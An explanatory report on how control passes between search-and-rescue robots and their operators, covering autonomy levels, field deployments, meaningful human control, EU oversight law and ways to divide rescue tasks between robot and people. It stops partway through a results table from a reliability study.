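# Adaptive automation in search-and-rescue robots: how control passes between robot and operator

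## What rescue robots do and how they are controlled today

Search-and-rescue robots are ground vehicles, legged machines and drones that fire services and disaster teams send into places too dangerous, too tight or too large for people to search quickly. A person still drives most of the ground robots remotely, but onboard software can often do part of the work, such as steering around an obstacle or flying a search pattern. A system uses adaptive automation when the software's share of the work changes during the task in response to the situation, the robot or the operator.

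After a parking garage in New York collapsed in 2023, the danger of a secondary collapse kept firefighters and rescue dogs out, so the fire department sent in a robot. In *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations*, Petrillo quotes Michael Leo, captain of the department's robotics unit, as saying that robots usually struggle with rubble, but this one could keep to the ramps and open spaces and collect data with its sensors. On a mission like this, the incident commander, who runs the whole response, might ask the operator a question while the robot is halfway down a ramp. The operator, who is outside watching the robot's camera feed, would have to look away to answer. The robot could stand still until the operator looks back, or its software could take over the walking and continue down the ramp. If it continues, the operator has to know that it did and be able to take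 back control where the ramp ends in rubble.

The commander's question is invented, but Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) say in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* that such interruptions are very common, because robot operators have to keep telling the rest of the team what they see.

### Levels of autonomy and the person's place

A handover is the process of passing control between robot and operator, in either direction. It has four steps: a signal, its acceptance, the transfer and a confirmation. In a robot takeover, the software takes control, for example to walk the robot down a ramp, and in a human takeover, the operator takes it back, for example when the robot reaches rubble. A transfer without a confirmation is risky because it can leave both the operator and the software steering, or neither.

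A handover changes the robot's level of autonomy, which is how much it decides and does itself at a given moment. At the lowest level, teleoperation, a person drives the robot directly from a distance. According to *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019), full teleoperation covers every function of the robot and depends on a continuous data link. At the highest level, full autonomy, the robot controls everything.

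Much of the useful range lies between the two, in directed autonomy, where the robot acts by itself while the operator gives it tasks, waypoints or priority areas. In an earlier experiment by Chiou and colleagues, the operator could click on a point on a map and let the robot find its own way there, or drive it with a joypad. Police in Oswego County, New York, used both levels at one house, according to *Oswego County Uses Spot to Help Keep First Responders and the Community* by Boston Dynamics, the robot's manufacturer. An officer steered the four-legged robot to the front door of a man who had barricaded himself inside, then selected a command on a tablet, and the robot opened the door by itself. A design may let only the operator change the level (human-initiated control), only the robot's software (robot-initiated control), or both (mixed-initiative control).

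Other terms describe the person's role. A person in the loop approves each action before the robot carries it out. A person on the loop supervises while the robot acts, and can intervene. A person off the loop neither approves nor supervises, whether by design or because the radio link has failed. Writers use "in the loop" loosely. Chiou and colleagues write that deployments of such robots always require a human in the loop, but the robots they have in mind are mostly teleoperated, so the person does far more than approve actions. The phrase can cover both a person who authorises every movement and a person who watches a screen, so anyone judging a system needs to know what the person in it does. Neither arrangement guarantees meaningful human control, which requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to a person who understands both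 the system and their own responsibility for it.

Experiments on handovers often measure the operator as well as the robot. One such measure is situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator in the garage might see a crack in a ceiling, understand that the slab has lost its support, and expect it to fall if the robot brushes against a column. Someone who has just taken back the controls may see the crack but not understand what it means or what could happen next.

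The workload score (NASA-TLX) comes from a standard questionnaire that the operator fills in after the task. The operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and these ratings are combined into one number, usually between 0 and 100. A higher score means the task felt more demanding. The score covers the task as a whole, so it cannot show when the load became too much.

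### The work, and the hazards it spares people

Firefighters have to shore up a collapsed building before they can search it. San Bernardino County's *A new tool for firefighter safety* (2026) describes a small four-legged robot that can go in before the shoring, map the layout and look for victims. For tighter gaps, Petrillo describes a snake robot from Carnegie Mellon University with 16 links, each about two inches long and two inches across. A tether connects it to the operator, who looks through a camera in its head and chooses where it goes. Its inventor, Howie Choset, says rescuers used it after an earthquake in Mexico.

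The hazards at fires are heat, smoke, explosions and falling roofs. Robots sent to fires may carry water or only observe. In the Dutch village of Rutten, fire crews from three regions, including Rotterdam-Rijnmond, sent two firefighting robots named Brutus and Fikthor into a burning building. Security Management's *Drones en robots van Team Digitale Verkenning afgelopen jaar 330 in actie* reports that the crews used the robots' cameras and a drone outside to see where to aim the water. A second drone flew indoors to check whether the structure was safe enough for firefighters to enter.

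At a chemical accident, firefighters have to spend time putting on protective suits before they can walk into the danger zone and take the first measurements. A robot can take those measurements while the crew is still dressing. TU Graz's *Four-Legged Detection Robots for Safe Firefighting Operations* (2026) describes a remote-controlled walking robot that does this with instruments fire services already use, and sends back pollutant concentrations and a camera picture.

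Mines and tunnels combine unstable roofs and bad air with rock that blocks radio signals, so the operator may lose contact with the robot where it is most useful. Large areas take a long time to search, so rescuers use drones to search water, woodland and industrial sites from above. At a wildfire, drones can show commanders where the fire front is without anyone driving towards it.

### Why people still drive most of them

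After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, rescuers used several robots to inspect areas beneath the debris and enter voids that neither people nor dogs could reach. The robots spared people some of the danger, but they were hard to drive. Chiou and colleagues describe exhausted, sleep-deprived operators who had very little sensor information because of dust and poor light, and who made mistakes. Field studies of that response and later ones concluded that robots should actively assist their operators.

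Ten years later, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and three reactors melted down. Responders sent in military-grade robots to inspect the buildings and measure radiation. The operators were plant workers with only brief training, who drove the robots for many hours under severe stress, wearing hazmat suits while dosimeter alarms went off around them. The robots had various autonomous functions that might have handled some of the work, but the operators did not trust the autonomy and relied on pure teleoperation.

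Chiou and colleagues give three reasons why autonomy remains rare in such work. The sites are unstructured and keep changing, as a partly collapsed building does. The work requires talking with victims and using human judgment when information is incomplete, such as when deciding whether a victim is alive or a risk is worth taking. Finally, industries in which an error can be catastrophic tend to be conservative and distrust autonomous systems.

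These reasons support different conclusions. Unstructured ground is a reason not to let software drive, but a weaker one as the software improves. The need for judgment would remain even if the robot walked perfectly, but it applies to particular decisions. A person can decide whether a victim is alive without having steered the robot around every piece of concrete on the way. Distrust may be well founded or may only reflect inexperience with the machine, and the experience at Fukushima alone is not enough to tell which, since nobody there compared the two ways of driving.

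Both the operator and the equipment limit teleoperation. Operators tire more and make more errors when they have a second task to do at the same time or have gone without sleep, according to *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023). The Rosenbauer RM35, a commercial firefighting robot in Petrillo's survey, has a remote-control range of 700 feet but a video range of 350 feet. Between those distances, the operator can still send commands but no longer gets video from the robot.

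### In service and on trial in 2025 and 2026

The Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD) has used the Thermite RS3, a 3,500-pound tracked vehicle with a water cannon and a plow, since October 2020. The LAFD explained at the time that the operator drives it with a controller that shows high-definition video, which makes it a clear case of teleoperation. *A fire department's robot goes where firefighters can't* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that on its first day the robot pushed into a burning industrial building after commanders had pulled their crews out.

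Over roughly the next three years, the department assigned the RS3 to 39 fires. Richard Diede, the captain who supervises the department's heavy equipment, told Petrillo that the robot's thermal camera could also detect victims, but described its usual work as defensive firefighting at commercial buildings. Its record therefore provides evidence mainly about fighting fires and little about finding people.

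The department still uses robots in this way. In January 2026, a fire burned 154 feet inside a culvert, beneath a wooden parking structure. Firehouse's *Robot Helps LAFD Extinguish Debris Fire in Tunnel* (2026) reports that crews sent in a robot so they could stay away from the flames and toxic smoke. Diede wrote in October, in Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), that the technology's greatest value is that it lets crews fight a fire without entering conditions they might not survive.

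In the Netherlands, digital reconnaissance teams (Team Digitale Verkenning), a national fire-service specialism, operate robots and drones. The teams went out 330 times in 2023 and 375 times in 2024. By then more than 200 firefighters had specialist training, for example as drone pilots, and Rotterdam-Rijnmond had a team, as Security Management's *Steeds vaker inzet van drones en robots tijdens incidenten* reports. For 2025, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the annual report of the national public safety institute NIPV, gives no count but describes the teams as available around the clock and regularly deployed. An unofficial log of emergency calls, 112radar, lists 207 call-outs for the Rotterdam team's vehicle, the latest on 10 August 2026 for a person in the water. None of these totals separates drones from ground robots, so they don't show how often a robot entered a building.

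In Ukraine, rescuers in Kyiv use robots among unstable walls and unexploded objects, under the threat of a second strike on the same place. The city's rescue service has a robotics and drone team, whose first five female operators joined in April 2025. One of them, Inna Kovtun, trained in Austria and Germany and now heads the team. In UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike* (November 2026), she called robots "a support tool" that will never replace people, though excellent in skilled hands. One of her team's machines lifts wrecked vehicles, which can block the way to a damaged building.

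Other services have acquired robots more recently, and their announcements cover intended use more than results. San Bernardino County presented its robot in June 2026. In September, Chile's firefighters received a remote-controlled tracked robot for high-risk fires (24horas, *Así funciona el robot que debuta y se suma a Bomberos*, 2026). In South Korea, Hyundai says an unmanned vehicle it developed with the National Fire Agency has already been used at a factory fire, a claim that Rocking Robots' *Hyundai unveils unmanned firefighting robot for high risk fire scenes* takes from the company's own campaign footage.

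The walking robots are mostly still being tested. Emergency services have used the Austrian detection robot in large hazardous-materials drills, and Gerald Steinbauer-Wagner, a TU Graz robotics researcher who speaks for the project, says that field-ready systems are still rare. In Slovenia, the Jožef Stefan Institute (2026) and the Trbovlje fire brigade tested a robot dog in August that inspected buildings with a thermal camera and carried heavy equipment upstairs. *Fire-suited robot dog withstood 1,832 Fahrenheit blaze in tests* (Tyson, 2026) reports that a robot in China operated for ten minutes at that temperature (1,000°C) without damage. The result concerns the robot's insulation and doesn't show how well anyone could steer it through a burning building.

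One of the smallest of these trials may be the most useful for deciding whether to send a robot at all. Naomi van Dam, a student on placement at the NIPV, set up two training scenarios in which a hazardous-materials team from Drenthe worked with a reconnaissance robot. Holland High Tech's *Reconnaissance robot and fire brigade* (2026) reports from her observations and interviews that people were still faster in straightforward situations, while the robot was valuable in complex, confusing and high-risk ones. Two scenarios with one team are too few to establish exactly when a robot is worth sending, but they suggest that a fire service needs a rule for when to deploy the robot before it needs one for who drives it.

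Drones have moved further towards autonomy than ground robots. The Belgian operator Citymesh runs an automated drone network for emergency services and reports nearly 3,000 flights beyond the pilot's line of sight in 2025. Dutch fire services are still testing self-flying drones that give an early picture of wildfires without a pilot at a joystick, according to Security Management's *Snellere beeldvorming van natuurbranden door drones en AI*. In Veenendaal, a trial that began in June 2026 sends live drone footage from five business parks to the control room and the local fire crew, according to sUAS News' *Control room tests deployment of drones at incidents in Veenendaal* (2026). The difference between drones and ground robots fits the first of the three reasons for teleoperation, because open air has far fewer obstacles than a collapsed building.

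### What autonomy can do now

Mapping is the most mature capability of rescue robots. A robot measures distances to the surfaces around it, usually with a laser scanner or depth cameras, and matches each new set of measurements to the previous ones. The software uses the match to work out how far the robot has moved, then adds the new surfaces to the map. This needs no satellite signal, so it works indoors and underground. But small errors accumulate, and smoke, dust or a long featureless corridor can spoil the match.

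To explore, the software marks each part of the map as free, blocked or unknown, plans a path to a place where free space borders the unknown, and repeats the process with the enlarged map. In 2019, *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* reported that robots able to search a whole area, locate every object of interest and return a marked map still existed only as experimental systems.

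Three years later, researchers ran such systems on physical test courses. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 missions modelled on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which teams of robots searched underground sites for planted objects. Operators also watched runs in which the robots worked without them. Some were impressed, one by how the robots "split themselves up", and on some courses an operator saw few points where directing the robots would have been faster. Elsewhere, operators found the robots' choices less efficient, less direct, and inconsistent in ways that a person would have corrected. These are the opinions of people who knew the systems well, and they come from searches for planted objects with no lives at stake.

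Finding victims is harder to automate than navigation. Software can mark human shapes in camera images and warm spots in thermal images, and it can keep doing so after an operator would tire. But a victim under dust and rubble may show neither a human outline nor much heat, and a warm pipe may look like a body, so it is best for an operator to check each detection. Chiou and colleagues include whether a victim is alive among the judgments that need a person.

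Results from simulation can look much better than this. Crawford, in *Blaze-Battling Bots Ahead*, reports an AI technique that reached and extinguished two fires with a success rate of 99.67 percent. The tests used a hybrid approach, and trials with several vehicles under real conditions were still to come. The researchers expect work in the coming years to focus on problems that are hard to simulate. One proposal for coping with such problems is to have the robot report its own limits. *Situational awareness in robot dogs*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes robot dogs that would continually tell a remote supervisor how well their knowledge and skills fit the situation.

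## Stating what must stay under human control

A fire service's contract might require that "humans stay in control" of a robot, but that requirement is too vague for an engineer to implement or test. An operator who watches a screen and understands little of what it shows would satisfy it. The most developed attempt to be more specific comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats adopted the principle of meaningful human control without agreeing on what it meant. Under this principle, people, not computers, stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and are morally responsible for them.

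Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed the two conditions of meaningful human control given earlier. They first explain why a person's presence is not enough. Someone in the loop may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may press a button whenever a light comes on, with no information to judge by. Even a person with real influence may be unable to respond well under the circumstances or may misjudge what the machine can do.

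### Tracking and tracing

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. A robot tracks whether someone is lying in its path if it would register a person when one is there and would not when the path is clear. It must also track what people would want done about that fact, so that its behaviour changes when their reasons change.

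A system can give correct results without tracking the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A rescue robot that recognises victims only by their warmth could pass every drill with heated dummies, then miss a cold person covered in dust. Testers therefore have to vary the relevant fact, such as whether a victim is present, separately from the cues that usually accompany it, such as warmth.

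The condition does not specify whose reasons count, and designers and lawmakers have relevant reasons as well as the operator. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, address this question for cars that can drive themselves or let a person drive. They order reasons by how close they are to the action, from the immediate intention to steer to the plan to get home safely. One simple rule they suggest is that the car should follow a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. A rescue robot built on this rule would not obey a joystick command to enter a stairwell that the incident commander wants to keep clear for crews.

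Separating people from machines can improve tracking, as can better software. Separate lanes would keep an automated car away from cyclists it cannot handle, and a commander can keep crews off the floor where a robot is moving by itself.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. A person can be responsible because of a choice made well before the event. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

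The same person must have both kinds of understanding. In one of the paper's military examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so neither group has both. The same could happen at a collapsed building if the manufacturer knows that the robot's detector misses buried victims, but the incident commander does not know this and declares a room empty because the robot found no one. Training the commander would help prevent this error, whereas a contract clause making the commander liable would only determine who is blamed.

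Neither condition guarantees good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and its behaviour can be traced to the commander.

### From four properties to four requirements

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to bring the two conditions closer to engineering. The group, which included engineers, designers and philosophers, developed four properties through discussion and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software, but did not test them in an experiment.

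A system should first have an explicit moral operating domain. Car makers already specify the roads and weather their automation is designed for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what a system ought to do, as well as what it can do. A rescue robot may be able to climb a heap of rubble but have to stay off it because its weight could crush someone underneath. Engineers can enforce some limits in software, for example with a virtual fence, but moral limits remain imprecise, so people have to decide when to depart from them.

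*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar document for software agents that act over long periods, such as one that handles a researcher's correspondence. The document sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. These conditions are the most useful part for a rescue robot, because an engineer can turn each one into a trigger. They can also specify which morally sensitive decisions stay with people.

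The second property is that people and software have compatible mental models of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. The dangerous mismatch is over who has control, because it can leave nobody steering, for example after a handover without confirmation. The models do not have to be identical, so an operator needs to know where the robot's map is unreliable but does not need the full map.

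The third property is that a person should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The Rosenbauer firefighting robot can violate this because its remote control has a longer range than its video, so the operator's authority extends further than their ability. An alert in the last second can also violate it, because it leaves a person formally in charge when it is too late for them to do anything useful.

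*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write software, describes how, when an organisation ignores this rule, responsibility goes to whoever was closest to the failure, even if that person could not have stopped it. One remedy is to move the responsibility to the role that already holds the controls. In a fire service, the officer who sends a robot beyond video range might then answer for that decision instead of the operator.

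The fourth property connects the system's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if the robot carries it out. An investigator should also be able to find the human decisions behind any outcome. A log can help the investigator trace those decisions, but it cannot make anyone aware of their responsibility. There is some evidence that the robot's messages can help with this awareness. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) found that people took on greater moral responsibility when a software agent explained the possible consequences.

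The table applies each property to a rescue robot. Its requirements and tests are examples and do not come from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues.

| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | The robot stops and asks the operator whenever it meets a situation on an agreed list, such as a person blocking its path or two victims when it can help only one. | Stage every listed situation repeatedly. The robot fails if it proceeds by itself even once. |
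| Compatible mental models | During the mission, the operator can say who is steering and what the robot will do next. | Pause the exercise at random moments, ask both questions and compare the answers with the robot's log. |
| Ability and authority | Wherever the operator is responsible for the robot's movement, they can see its path and stop it before it reaches a hazard. | Place hazards on the route and record where the robot stops. Repeat with delayed video and at the edge of radio range. |
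| Links to responsible people | For every movement the software chose, the log leads to the person who allowed it, and that person knew they were responsible. | Have an outsider trace a random sample of movements. Ask each person what they were responsible for before showing them the log. |

The fire service has to set the pass marks, such as how many correct answers are enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat each property as a matter of degree and do not specify how much of it a given system needs. They consider all four necessary, so a system that entirely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still not be.

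### Whether tracking can settle who is responsible

Some writers on meaningful human control hold that the people whose reasons a system tracks are also the people responsible for what it does. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that this does not always follow.

He first separates two meanings of "reason". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as the belief that it will rain. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, such as actual rain. The two can differ, and when they do, a system should follow the facts. If an operator wants the robot to cross a slab quickly because they believe nobody is under it, but somebody is, the robot should respond to the fact that a person is there.

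But such facts may be reasons for everyone. Philosophers call these reasons agent-neutral, and on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral. The trapped person's life then gives the operator, the incident commander and the manufacturer the same reason to stop the robot. If the robot stops, it has responded to a reason they all share, so we cannot tell from its response which of them is responsible.

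Veluwenkamp sees three solutions. Defenders of the theory can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting moral theories that many people accept. They can let the system track motivating reasons instead, but then it would follow people's mistakes. The theory would also lose its basis in accounts of individual responsibility, which concern the ability to act on good reasons. He prefers the third option, in which tracking governs only how the system behaves and tracing alone determines who is responsible.

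Baum and colleagues reply that roles can tie a reason to a person. A supervisor's post gives them a duty towards particular students, even if everyone has some reason to care about students. Similarly, an incident commander has duties to the crews under their command that a passer-by does not. When a system follows reasons that come from someone's role, tracking does identify that person. Baum and colleagues accept that their reply works only where there is such a person.

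*Human-controllable AI* (2025) also defends tracking, calling it foundational for closing the responsibility gap because it connects the system's behaviour to human motives. The paper restates the view Veluwenkamp attacks but does not answer his point that several people may share the same reason.

A fire service suits the reply about roles, because ranks and duties are usually fixed before the alarm. But the assignment of roles then mostly determines who is responsible, and someone still has to do the tracing, which means checking that the person in each role understands the robot and accepts the responsibility. Veluwenkamp's division is therefore safer for designers, who can use tracking to specify what the robot must respond to and tracing to establish who is responsible.

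Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a problem that affects both conditions. Sometimes the relevant reasons, even when fully known and properly weighed, show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. One of his examples is choosing which of two patients receives an organ. A system could assign a number to every consideration and calculate a winner, but doing so would impose a precision that the reasons lack. The problem also weakens tracing, because a doctor who learns only that the software favoured one patient for their age cannot justify passing over the other, who also had good reasons in their favour.

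The same problem can arise when two victims are trapped and only one robot is available. Some theorists would have the system make no recommendation in such cases, though Kozlovski warns that this could make it much less useful if such cases are common. For a rescue robot, that loss of usefulness seems acceptable, since it can still report where the victims are and how stable the structure is while a person decides. This is another reason to put the choice between victims on the list of situations in which the robot must stop and ask.

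### Whether variable autonomy secures control

In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) go further and propose variable autonomy as a means of ensuring meaningful human control. Variable autonomy, which includes adaptive automation, means that a system's level of autonomy can change during use. They argue that building such a system well requires deciding who may transfer control of what, to whom, when and why. These decisions give each person a defined role, and each person needs enough information to act in it. Accountability, responsibility and transparency would therefore be part of the design from the start.

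Methnani and colleagues use the Apple Card as their worked example. Some customers accused the credit card's lending algorithm of discriminating against women. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy would have made a particular person responsible for examining a disputed decision and given them the power to change it.

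The example supports the value of clear roles, but a robot on a failing floor cannot wait days for a decision as a credit appeal can. The paper contains no experiment, and its authors warn that a person may not respond to a request for input and that assuming they will take over immediately can be disastrous in high-risk situations. It also does not show that a written division of roles will match what people do under stress, or that operators will keep enough situation awareness to use their authority after the robot has been driving for a while.

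When the software is allowed to change the level of autonomy by itself, the control switcher must also satisfy tracking and tracing, because it can take over at the wrong moment and remove control from the person who was supposed to have it. Variable autonomy gives people an opportunity to exercise control, but tests are needed to show whether they do. Verhagen (2024) proposed checking this in simulated firefighting by combining measures of traceability with interviews.

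### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the main legal duty of human oversight. It applies only to high-risk AI systems. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing the system must be able to:

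- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a fire service, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with the second and third of the four properties. Article 14 does not require a list of moral decisions that the robot must leave to people, so a fire service that wants one should put it in the contract. Baum and colleagues argue that setting such limits in advance is itself a form of oversight in line with Article 14, provided people can still intervene when a trigger requires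 it.

The Act does not automatically classify rescue robots as high-risk. One of the two ways a system can qualify is by having a use listed in Annex III. The list does not name search-and-rescue robots, but it does include AI for classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities, and triaging emergency patients. A robot that only maps a building would not fall under these entries, but software that ranks victims for treatment might.

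An AI system can also be high-risk through product law. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, and if those laws require an outside body to assess that product. Annex I includes machinery law. Whether a robot's software counts as a safety component depends on what it does. Software that keeps the robot from hitting people may be one, but software that recognises victims is not one merely because it runs on a robot.

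The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) helps to define which functions must stay under human control. It requires outside assessment of safety functions based on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable how far this wording covers a model that stops learning before sale, so a manufacturer should settle the classification with an assessment body early.

The Regulation also sets requirements that do not depend on the AI Act's high-risk category. Mobile machinery with an autonomous mode must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and warn of dangers that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function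 is active. A manufacturer whose robot is meant to keep searching after its radio link fails will have to reconcile that plan with this rule.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. In December 2026 the older Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, still governs new machines.

The 2024 text of the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for duties on the high-risk uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2027 for duties under the product route. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, and the negotiations that followed also covered how the Act should treat machinery. Buyers and manufacturers should therefore check both the dates and the product route in the current consolidated Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, rather than in the 2024 version.

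## Dividing the work between robot and people

A task such as searching the ground floor is too large to give to either a robot or an operator alone. The robot may measure the rooms faster than a person but mistake someone lying down for a heap of clothing. Designers therefore need to split each task into steps, decide who should do each step, and work out how the people and the robot will depend on each other.

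### Splitting and rating a task

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automated work into four steps, roughly sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. A robot in a void senses with its thermal camera, interprets a warm spot as a possible victim, decides to move closer, and drives there. Designers can automate each step to a different degree, so the robot might drive by itself but leave the warm spot for the operator to interpret.

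The robot and operator can also share a single step of the task. In TEAMS, a firefighting system that Verhagen built, the robot proposes three places to go next and explains them, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there. The four people who tried it in person liked it, but 26 others, who only watched a video, rated it worse than teleoperation for workload, situation awareness and usability. Sharing a decision can add work, since the operator has to read and compare the proposals.

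*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes direct work, which brings a team closer to its goal, from indirect work, such as supervising, standing by and handing over. A realistic division of work includes both, because someone usually has to supervise the steps that the robot takes over.

Designers can then rate each step on five points: danger to people, time available, whether a mistake can be undone, the robot's reliability at that step, and moral weight. Considering the ratings in a fixed order is safer than adding them together, because in a total, a robot's excellent driving would offset the moral weight of a decision about who lives.

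If a step involves a morally sensitive decision, a person makes that decision. For other steps, the division of work depends on both how reliable the robot is and whether its mistakes can be reversed. A robot that often takes a wrong turn in an empty corridor can still drive itself, because the operator can notice the mistake and send it back. If a mistake would be permanent, a person should approve the action unless tests have shown that the robot is very reliable at it.

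If a situation would get worse before a person could answer, the fire service has to decide in advance what the robot does in the meantime, such as stopping or backing out. A short deadline alone does not justify letting the robot make a moral decision.

Danger to people mostly affects who should carry out the action, because an operator outside the building can still interpret the pictures and make the decisions safely. The danger rating also has to include any danger the robot poses to nearby crews and victims.

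### What each party must observe, predict and direct

The robot's steps and the people's steps affect each other even when the work is cleanly divided. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) made this the premise of coactive design, in which designers study how team members depend on each other before choosing which autonomous capabilities to build. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) they argued that levels of autonomy are an insufficient model for designing complex teams, largely because they leave out this dependence. For example, a designer may know that a robot will work in directed autonomy without knowing that its operator needs to see the next waypoint.

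*Coactive Design* (2014) names three requirements. Observability means each party can see what matters about the other's state and the task. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does. To analyse a step, the designer lists who could do it, who could help, and what they would have to observe, predict and direct for that help to work.

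Suppose a robot has to close a gas valve while the operator watches for mistakes. The operator can help only if the video shows the valve's label and position, the screen shows which way the gripper will turn, and a stop command works mid-turn. The robot must detect when the operator takes hold of the joystick, have information about where crews will walk next, and be able to ask for help when the valve sticks.

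There is some evidence that being able to predict a robot's movements helps operators catch its errors early. *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue* (Gabrecht, 2016) describes simulated rescue searches in which the operator's map showed the robot's next stopping points. In interviews, 15 of the 39 participants said the points helped them predict the robot's movements. Sixteen said they used the points to spot areas the robot was about to skip, so that they could take over and search there themselves.

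### A worked example

The table divides five tasks between robot and people in an imagined, partly collapsed building. A fire service would have to replace these judgments with its own, based on its robot and crews.

| Task | Ratings that matter most | Robot | People | What the operator must observe, predict and direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a void | Entering is very dangerous for a rescuer. A wrong turn is easy to undo, but a missed victim may die. | Senses, maps and drives. Marks possible victims. | The operator checks every mark and any area the robot skipped. The incident commander decides when to end the search. | See which areas the cameras have covered, know the next stopping point, and send the robot back to look again. |
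| Closing a valve | Leaking gas leaves little time. Closing the wrong valve could cut off water that crews need. | Finds the valve, turns it after approval, and measures whether the flow has stopped. | Someone who knows the building identifies the valve. The operator approves the turn. | See the label and the valve's position, know which way the gripper will turn, and stop it partway. |
| Moving debris | A collapse is permanent and could crush someone underneath. The robot cannot reliably tell which pieces support the pile. | Grips and lifts one piece. Stops if the load shifts. | A structural specialist chooses the piece. The operator approves each lift. | See the load on the arm and any movement in the pile, know the path of the lift, and halt it. |
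| Talking to a trapped person | The moral weight is high, and careless words can cause panic. | Carries the microphone, speaker and camera. Holds still. | A rescuer or medic talks, asks about injuries, and decides what to promise. | Hear and see the person, know whether the robot is about to move, and keep it in place. |
| Choosing whom to reach first | The moral weight is highest. The person who has to wait may die. | Reports locations, signs of life, routes and how sure it is of each. Ranks nobody. | The incident commander decides. | See what is still unknown about each victim, know what the robot will do while it waits, and redirect it. |

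The right division of a task can differ from site to site. If the debris is a few loose ceiling tiles on an open floor that the crew has already searched, a bad lift does little harm, and the operator could approve the whole job at once. The ratings can also change during a mission, for example if dust makes the victim detector much less reliable, so the designer should write down the conditions under which each allocation applies.

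The division of work should also specify, by name or rank, who does the tasks assigned to people. Gabrecht spent two weeks on a course for urban search-and-rescue technicians at the Fire Service College in England. She recommends training some of these technicians to use the robot and advises against creating an operator's post outside their team, because it would give the sector commander another source of information and more people to manage. She also wants the whole chain of command to know what the robot can do.

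### How reliable the robot must be to save time

A robot that works by itself can still cost time if people have to correct it often. Let *m* be the time a task takes by teleoperation, *a* the time it takes with a supervised robot that makes no mistakes, *e* the average number of mistakes per task, and *c* the time needed to correct one. Autonomy saves time when

*a* + *e* × *c* < *m*

If teleoperation takes ten minutes, the supervised robot takes seven, and each correction takes ten, the robot must average fewer than 0.3 mistakes per task to save time. If a correction takes only five minutes, the limit doubles to 0.6. No single level of reliability therefore suits every task. The calculation also omits the worst mistakes, because a victim whom both the robot and the operator miss adds no correction time.

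Gabrecht's third study directly tests this question. The 39 participants, staff and students at the University of Nottingham, searched simulated office buildings for victims and, in the harder runs, for hazard signs and bombs. They could let the robot drive and detect targets by itself or take over with a game controller, and she encouraged them to use the autonomous mode. One group had a robot that made no mistakes. The other two groups had robots with programmed reliability averaging 78 and 62 percent respectively, which meant one or two errors in each run. She later recruited 13 more people, who drove manually throughout and had no automatic target detection.

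| Robot | Targets the team found | Extra time, compared with the robot working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 86% | 34% |
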